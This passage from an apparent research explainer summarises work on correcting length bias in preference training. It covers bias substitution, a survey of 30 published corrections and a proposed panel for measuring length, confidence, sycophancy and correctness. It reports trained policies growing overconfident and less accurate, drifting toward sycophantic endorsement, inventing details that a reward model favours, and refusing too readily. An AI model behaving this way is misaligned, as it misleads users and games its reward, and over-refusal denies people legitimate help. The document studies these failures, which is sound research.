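where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are length's correlations with confidence and quality in the starting model's answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. This table adapts the proof to starting models whose longer answers hedge more, with $\beta = 1$:

| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
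|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the bias substitution row, as in the training experiment, answers become more confident and worse. However, the published proof uses a positive correlation between length and the second feature, so the second feature falls. The paper still classifies this as substitution because its definition includes any change in another spurious feature, even a desirable one.

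A developer who knew the true reward could score each test answer exactly, but couldn't predict from it which answers the policy would write after training, because those depend on the starting model.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the test answers don't come from the starting model. If the answers do come from the starting model and $\beta$ is known, a developer can estimate the trained policy's averages by weighting each answer in proportion to $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward used in training. This works poorly when the trained policy favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

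The theorem shows only that misleading cases exist. They may be rare, and fixed tests can still be useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models of varying quality. The other reward models scored the policies that each one produced, and the rank correlation between those scores and accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

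According to a companion theorem, a developer can identify the outcome by comparing answers from two policies, one optimised for the original reward and one for the corrected reward. The developer needs to measure the changes in average true reward and in the average of each spurious feature. This assumes that the developer can measure the true reward and knows which features are spurious. The paper defines the outcomes by these same averages, so the proof is short and the theorem is mainly useful as a list of what to measure.

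Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena score a policy's own answers but don't report changes in features such as confidence, so a developer could see a higher win rate and not notice that the policy had become overconfident.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none gave the evidence needed to certify success.

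| Evidence about the policy's answers | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but without adequate tracking of other biases | 12 |
| No measurement that isolated the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

One of the five is Singhal and colleagues' attempt to balance preference data by length. On RLCD, simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to standard PPO only 44% of the time. Another is Park and colleagues' (2024) version of DPO with a length penalty. In one setting, its win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. For two of the five, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' re-evaluation.

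The survey doesn't show that the other 25 corrections failed. FiMi-RM, one of the 12 with better results, had higher win rates with shorter answers, which is evidence of improvement. But none of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, so they could all have missed a change like the one in the GRPO experiment.

### Measuring the policy's own answers

Following this advice takes the least compute with best-of-N sampling. The developer samples, say, 64 answers to each prompt from a starting model, then picks the best one with the original reward and again with the corrected reward. Both rewards choose from the same answers, so any difference in the picks comes from the correction. A short PPO or GRPO run takes more compute, but it can reveal behaviour that is rare in the starting model's samples.

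For each method, the developer should report how the correction changes at least these four things:

- **Length:** the average number of tokens on ordinary prompts.
- **Confidence:** the average stated probability of being right on factual questions, with the AUROC.
- **Sycophancy:** how often the policy abandons a correct answer when the user objects, or agrees with a user's false claim.
- **Correctness:** accuracy on open-ended questions with known answers. A multiple-choice test isn't enough, since MMLU showed no decline in the GRPO experiment.

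For open-ended tasks without known answers, the developer needs a judge whose instructions don't just repeat the reward model's criteria. Otherwise, the judge may reward the same faults as the reward model does.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a useful design for the sycophancy test. For questions in which the user states a mistaken view, it compares the rewards for an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the mistake. It then increases N in best-of-N sampling to see whether behaviour shifts in the direction the reward difference predicts.

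Sycophancy belongs on the list even though it didn't clearly change in the GRPO experiment. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. After adjusting for model and prompt, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because disagreeing takes more explanation. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement. The finding is only a correlation, though, and the audit of Gemini models found the opposite relation for most prompts.

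The developer should repeat the measurements with at least two starting models from different families, such as a Llama and a Qwen model, and report each model's results separately. An average could hide a correction that helps one model and harms the other. When the measurements involve training runs, the interval should also reflect differences between seeds. In the GRPO experiment, asking more trivia questions would have done little to narrow the widest interval, but more runs would have helped.

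A correction can also change the spread of the reward scores. If it halves every reward difference, ranking accuracy stays the same, but training behaves as if the drift penalty had doubled. Reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction would reveal this.

If correctness falls, the developer can try the correction at a quarter, half and three quarters of its full strength. If any of these improves on the uncorrected reward, that suggests the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction may be removing something useful, such as the reward for a necessary explanation.

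### How far the result generalises

The training experiment used one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and limited answers to 256 tokens during training. A larger model may not lose the same 15 points of accuracy under a similar penalty.

The TriviaQA results also depend on a single judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which checked the answers against the known correct ones. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the penalty led to more refusals, though they consider this unlikely. If it did, some of the lost accuracy could come from unanswered questions instead of false answers. Reading a sample of the failed answers would be an easy way to check.

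Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, also applied a length penalty in PPO, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The win rate still declined late in training, and the policies became too quick to refuse. But the study didn't compare refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them.

In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author penalised the length of two models' reasoning while training them on mathematics with GRPO. The models' reasoning became more faithful in a test that gave them hints, and the other side effects, such as taking shortcuts, weren't very worrying. A length penalty may be safer in mathematics because answers are easy to check, whereas a reward model can give a high score to a short, confident mistake.

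Even thorough measurements cover only the features on the list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming "no substitution within the measured panel" instead of no substitution at all. A policy could pass all four checks and still invent supporting details, and a separate audit found that this same Skywork reward model favours invented details. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out, for example if a policy becomes overconfident about medicine and too cautious about history.
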